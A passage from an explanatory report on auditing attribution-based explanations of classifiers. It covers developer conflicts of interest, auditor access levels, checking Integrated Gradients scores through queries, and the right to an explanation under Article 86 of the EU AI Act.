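So far the auditor has computed the scores. Often the developer computes them instead, and a developer with something to lose can shape the attributions it supplies, which changes the likelihood ratio. The stronger invented method raises the alarm for 90% of classifiers that rely on the marker and 5% of those that don't. Suppose that when it would raise the alarm about a classifier that relies on the marker, the developer has a 50% chance of presenting a reassuring score instead. The probability of a reassuring score is then $0.10 + 0.90\cdot 0.5 = 0.55$ for a classifier that relies on the marker, compared with 0.95 for one that doesn't. The ratio is 0.58 instead of 0.11, so a reassuring score lowers a prior of 50% only to 37%, rather than to the 10% that an honest report would justify.

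Sebastian Bordt and colleagues argued in 2022 that this conflict of interest is typical when explanations are legally required. A rejected applicant and a bank want different things from an explanation, and the bank can choose among so many defensible methods and settings that the applicant can seldom prove it chose the wrong one. Günther and colleagues, who include Bordt, cite the work as showing that explanations computed after the fact don't serve their purpose in many legal contexts.

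What an auditor can verify depends on access.

| What the auditor receives | What the auditor can verify |
|---|---|
| One decision with its scores | Whether the scores add up to the stated total |
| Many people's decisions and scores | Whether the explanations contradict each other |
| Free use of the classifier, without its weights | The effect of any intervention, and some scores |
| The weights | All the scores, with calibration on fine-tuned copies |
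| The weights and the training data | The same, with calibration on newly trained networks |

Pooling explanations is the weakest of the checks that involve more than one case. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) found that it can take a very large number of queries when inputs have many features. If an explanation holds only for very similar cases, only another very similar case can contradict it. For example, if the possible inputs fall into a million equally common groups and 1,000 people pool their explanations, there is only about a 40% chance that at least two of them belong to the same group. An auditor cannot check an explanation against other cases if it doesn't say which ones it covers.

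Free use of the classifier is much better, and it is enough to check a marker's IG score. The sum over all the marker's pixels $M$ is

$$\sum_{i\in M}\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = \int_0^1 \frac{d}{d\epsilon}F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x') + \epsilon\,(x - x')_M\big)\Big|_{\epsilon=0}\,d\alpha$$

where $(x - x')_M$ is the difference between film and baseline on the marker and zero elsewhere. At each point on the line, the auditor brightens the marker very slightly, dims it very slightly and divides the change in output by the size of the step. With 50 points this takes 100 runs, however many pixels the marker has. The classifier must accept blended images and report its outputs precisely, and the auditor must know that it is the same version that the hospital uses.

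The auditor needs independence from the developer as well as access. The auditor should choose the contrast, the threshold and the films, and should keep the films for the intervention secret until the developer can no longer change the classifier. If the developer makes these choices, the calculation can be correct but irrelevant to the audit.

### The right to an explanation in EU law

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of certain decisions. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on a high-risk system listed in an annex to the Act, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The organisation that uses the system, such as a bank,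 must provide the explanation, but it may not have access to the weights.

The annex includes systems that assess creditworthiness or select job applicants. A diagnostic X-ray classifier usually counts as high-risk because it is a medical device rather than because the annex lists it, so Article 86 probably does not cover the pneumonia case.

Under the Act's original timetable, Article 86 applied from 2 August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties but depends on the same category of high-risk systems, so it is uncertain whether people can effectively use the right before December 2027.

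Günther and colleagues doubt that current attribution methods satisfy Article 86 unless developers add assurances about the model or about how widely the explanation holds. They leave open whether adding these assurances would be enough or whether regulators should abandon the approach.

Their theorems concern whether an explanation helps predict the model's outputs for random new cases, while Article 86 concerns a decision about one person, so the theorems don't settle the legal question. A rejected applicant may learn what she needs from the statement that the bank's model would have accepted her with €5,000 less debt, even though this reveals little about other applicants. The bank can also test that statement directly by running the model again with the lower figure, but an IG score of −0.3 for debt has no such test. The score is the amount the method assigns to debt when it divides up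 the difference between the model's outputs for her and for a reference applicant. She would need to know the reference, the path and the method's record before she could use the score to contest the decision.
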